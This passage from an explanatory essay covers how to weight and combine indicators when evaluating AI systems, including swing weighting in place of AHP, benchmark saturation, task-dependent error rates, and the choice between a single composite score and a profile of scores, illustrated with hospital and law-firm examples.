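Decision analysts have objected to this feature of AHP for decades. Dyer (1990) called its rankings arbitrary, because nearly all published examples weight the criteria without reference to the options being ranked. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call asking how much someone prefers one measure to another "an inadequately defined question". Each member of the hospital's panel could have been imagining a different improvement in safety when they answered.

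### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the expert compares specific improvements instead. She imagines a system with the worst score on every indicator, which for X and Y is 0.72 for safety and 0.60 for robustness. She then chooses which score to raise to the best available. On tests of 100 questions, the choice is between 8 fewer harmful answers and 20 more odd or hostile inputs handled well.

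Suppose she chooses robustness. The analyst gives that swing 100 points and asks how many points the safety swing is worth. If she says 80, the weights are 0.556 for robustness and 0.444 for safety, and Y beats X on the rescaled scores by 0.556 to 0.444. Explainability gets a weight of 0, as it did in extent analysis, but here the zero is justified because explainability can't help anyone choose between X and Y.

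When two systems differ on two indicators, answering the swing question practically decides between them. The method is more useful with several systems, where the expert can't see the result of her answers so easily. The UK guide illustrates the method with a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but its weight should be low if all the cars are about equally safe.

Parnell and Trainor found that their students would say they understood swing weights and then go back to judging importance alone. They devised a table in which people sort indicators by importance along one axis and by how much the options vary on each indicator along the other. Indicators that are high on both must get the largest weights. The US Army used this table in 2005 to assess about 100 of its bases for possible closure.

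An analyst can keep AHP and change only the question she asks the expert. She can ask how much more valuable it would be to raise safety from 0.7 to 1 than to raise robustness from 0.5 to 1, instead of asking whether safety matters more than robustness. The expert can still answer on the Saaty scale, and the analyst can still turn the answer into a triangular fuzzy number.

The range should run from the lowest acceptable score to the best realistic one. If it runs from the worst to the best system tested, adding a new system can change the range and cause rank reversal. A fixed lower end also serves as the threshold.

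### When scores bunch near the top

AI systems improve quickly, and their scores on older tests tend to converge. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap/standard error)²)

An index near 1 means that the benchmark barely distinguishes the top models. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but keeping the test questions private made no clear difference.

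The figure of 29 is less certain than the general finding because it depends on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. To stop the largest tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions was treated as if it had 20. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

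Weights may not have their intended effect when the scores on an indicator are close together. Suppose that next year all the systems offered to the hospital score between 0.95 and 0.97 for safety and between 0.5 and 0.9 for robustness. With the first expert's weights, safety can change a raw total by at most 0.013, while robustness can change it by 0.092. The ranking would mostly reflect robustness, even though the weights put safety first. Rescaling the scores would instead give the small safety gap too much influence. It would count for 0.648 of the total, even though 2 points on a 500-question test is only 10 questions and could easily be due to chance.

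When every system exceeds the safety threshold by a similar margin, the hospital has little reason to use that test for ranking. It may need a harder test, since similar scores don't show that the systems are equally safe.

### When behaviour depends on the task

A weighted score also treats safety or accuracy as a fixed property of a system. In the law firm example, Reynolds imagines that lawyers check the assistant's memos before use, and that serious defects remain in 1 of 200 memos on one kind of employment question and in 18 of 200 on another. Someone who saw only the combined rate of 4.75% would not know that the firm can safely use the assistant for the first kind but not the second.

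Averages can hide instability even within one test. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. Scores for individual questions typically moved by almost seven percentage points, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the average score typically moved by less than one.

The hospital therefore needs to test systems on its own patients' questions, with the instructions, reference documents and staff checks that it plans to use. A public leaderboard can help it decide which systems to test, but even careful weighting won't turn the leaderboard's scores into a measure of how well a system works at the hospital. The hospital's own results also may not apply after the developer updates the model. Reynolds suggests repeating the parts of an evaluation that an update affects and keeping the rest, such as the questions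 and scoring rules.

### When weights outlast the models

Weights can go out of date even if the experts' priorities don't change. Swing weights depend on the range of scores, so they need revising when that range changes. Scores can also become unavailable. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that reports on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models no longer gave results for MMLU or for MATH-500, a mathematics test. The strongest models had come close to the maximum on both, although developers may also leave out a result for other reasons. A composite that gives weight to those tests would be missing the scores it needs.

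The OECD handbook recommends keeping weights constant when the purpose is to study how a fixed set of indicators develops over time, and changing them when the purpose is to set priorities. An AI evaluator who wants to do both could publish two series, one with the old tests and weights and one with the new, and run them side by side for at least one round.

### A single score or a profile

A buyer has to choose one system. A hospital that publishes its thresholds, scales and weights before receiving bids can't adjust them later to suit a favoured supplier, and losing bidders can check the arithmetic. A single score also makes progress easy to follow over several years, provided the tests and weights stay the same. The handbook adds that composite scores are easier for the public to interpret than a long list of indicators, and can draw attention to a subject.

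The handbook's own example shows how similar totals can hide large differences. On a UN index of technological achievement, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. But Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. The weights also affect the ranking. Among the 23 countries in the handbook's version of the index, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with AHP weights.

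The alternative is to publish a profile, which lists each system's scores on all the indicators without adding them up. Readers can then apply their own thresholds and see where a system is weak. If one system is worse than another on every indicator, they can reject it without using weights. A profile suits a public evaluation better than a single score because a hospital, a bank and a school have different priorities.

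Profiles also have drawbacks. Twenty indicators are hard to take in, and each developer can advertise the one where its system ranks first. Readers who need to choose a system will also weight the indicators in their heads, probably less consistently than they would with AHP. Each indicator is usually itself an average, so evaluators should keep the results for individual questions in case a buyer needs them.

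A profile is much easier to use if the evaluator adds the weight at which the winner changes. Below the hospital's original scores, the evaluator could note that B wins for anyone who gives safety more than 0.6 of the total weight on these scales. Readers then only have to decide whether safety deserves more than 0.6, which is much easier than deciding between 0.637 and 0.648.
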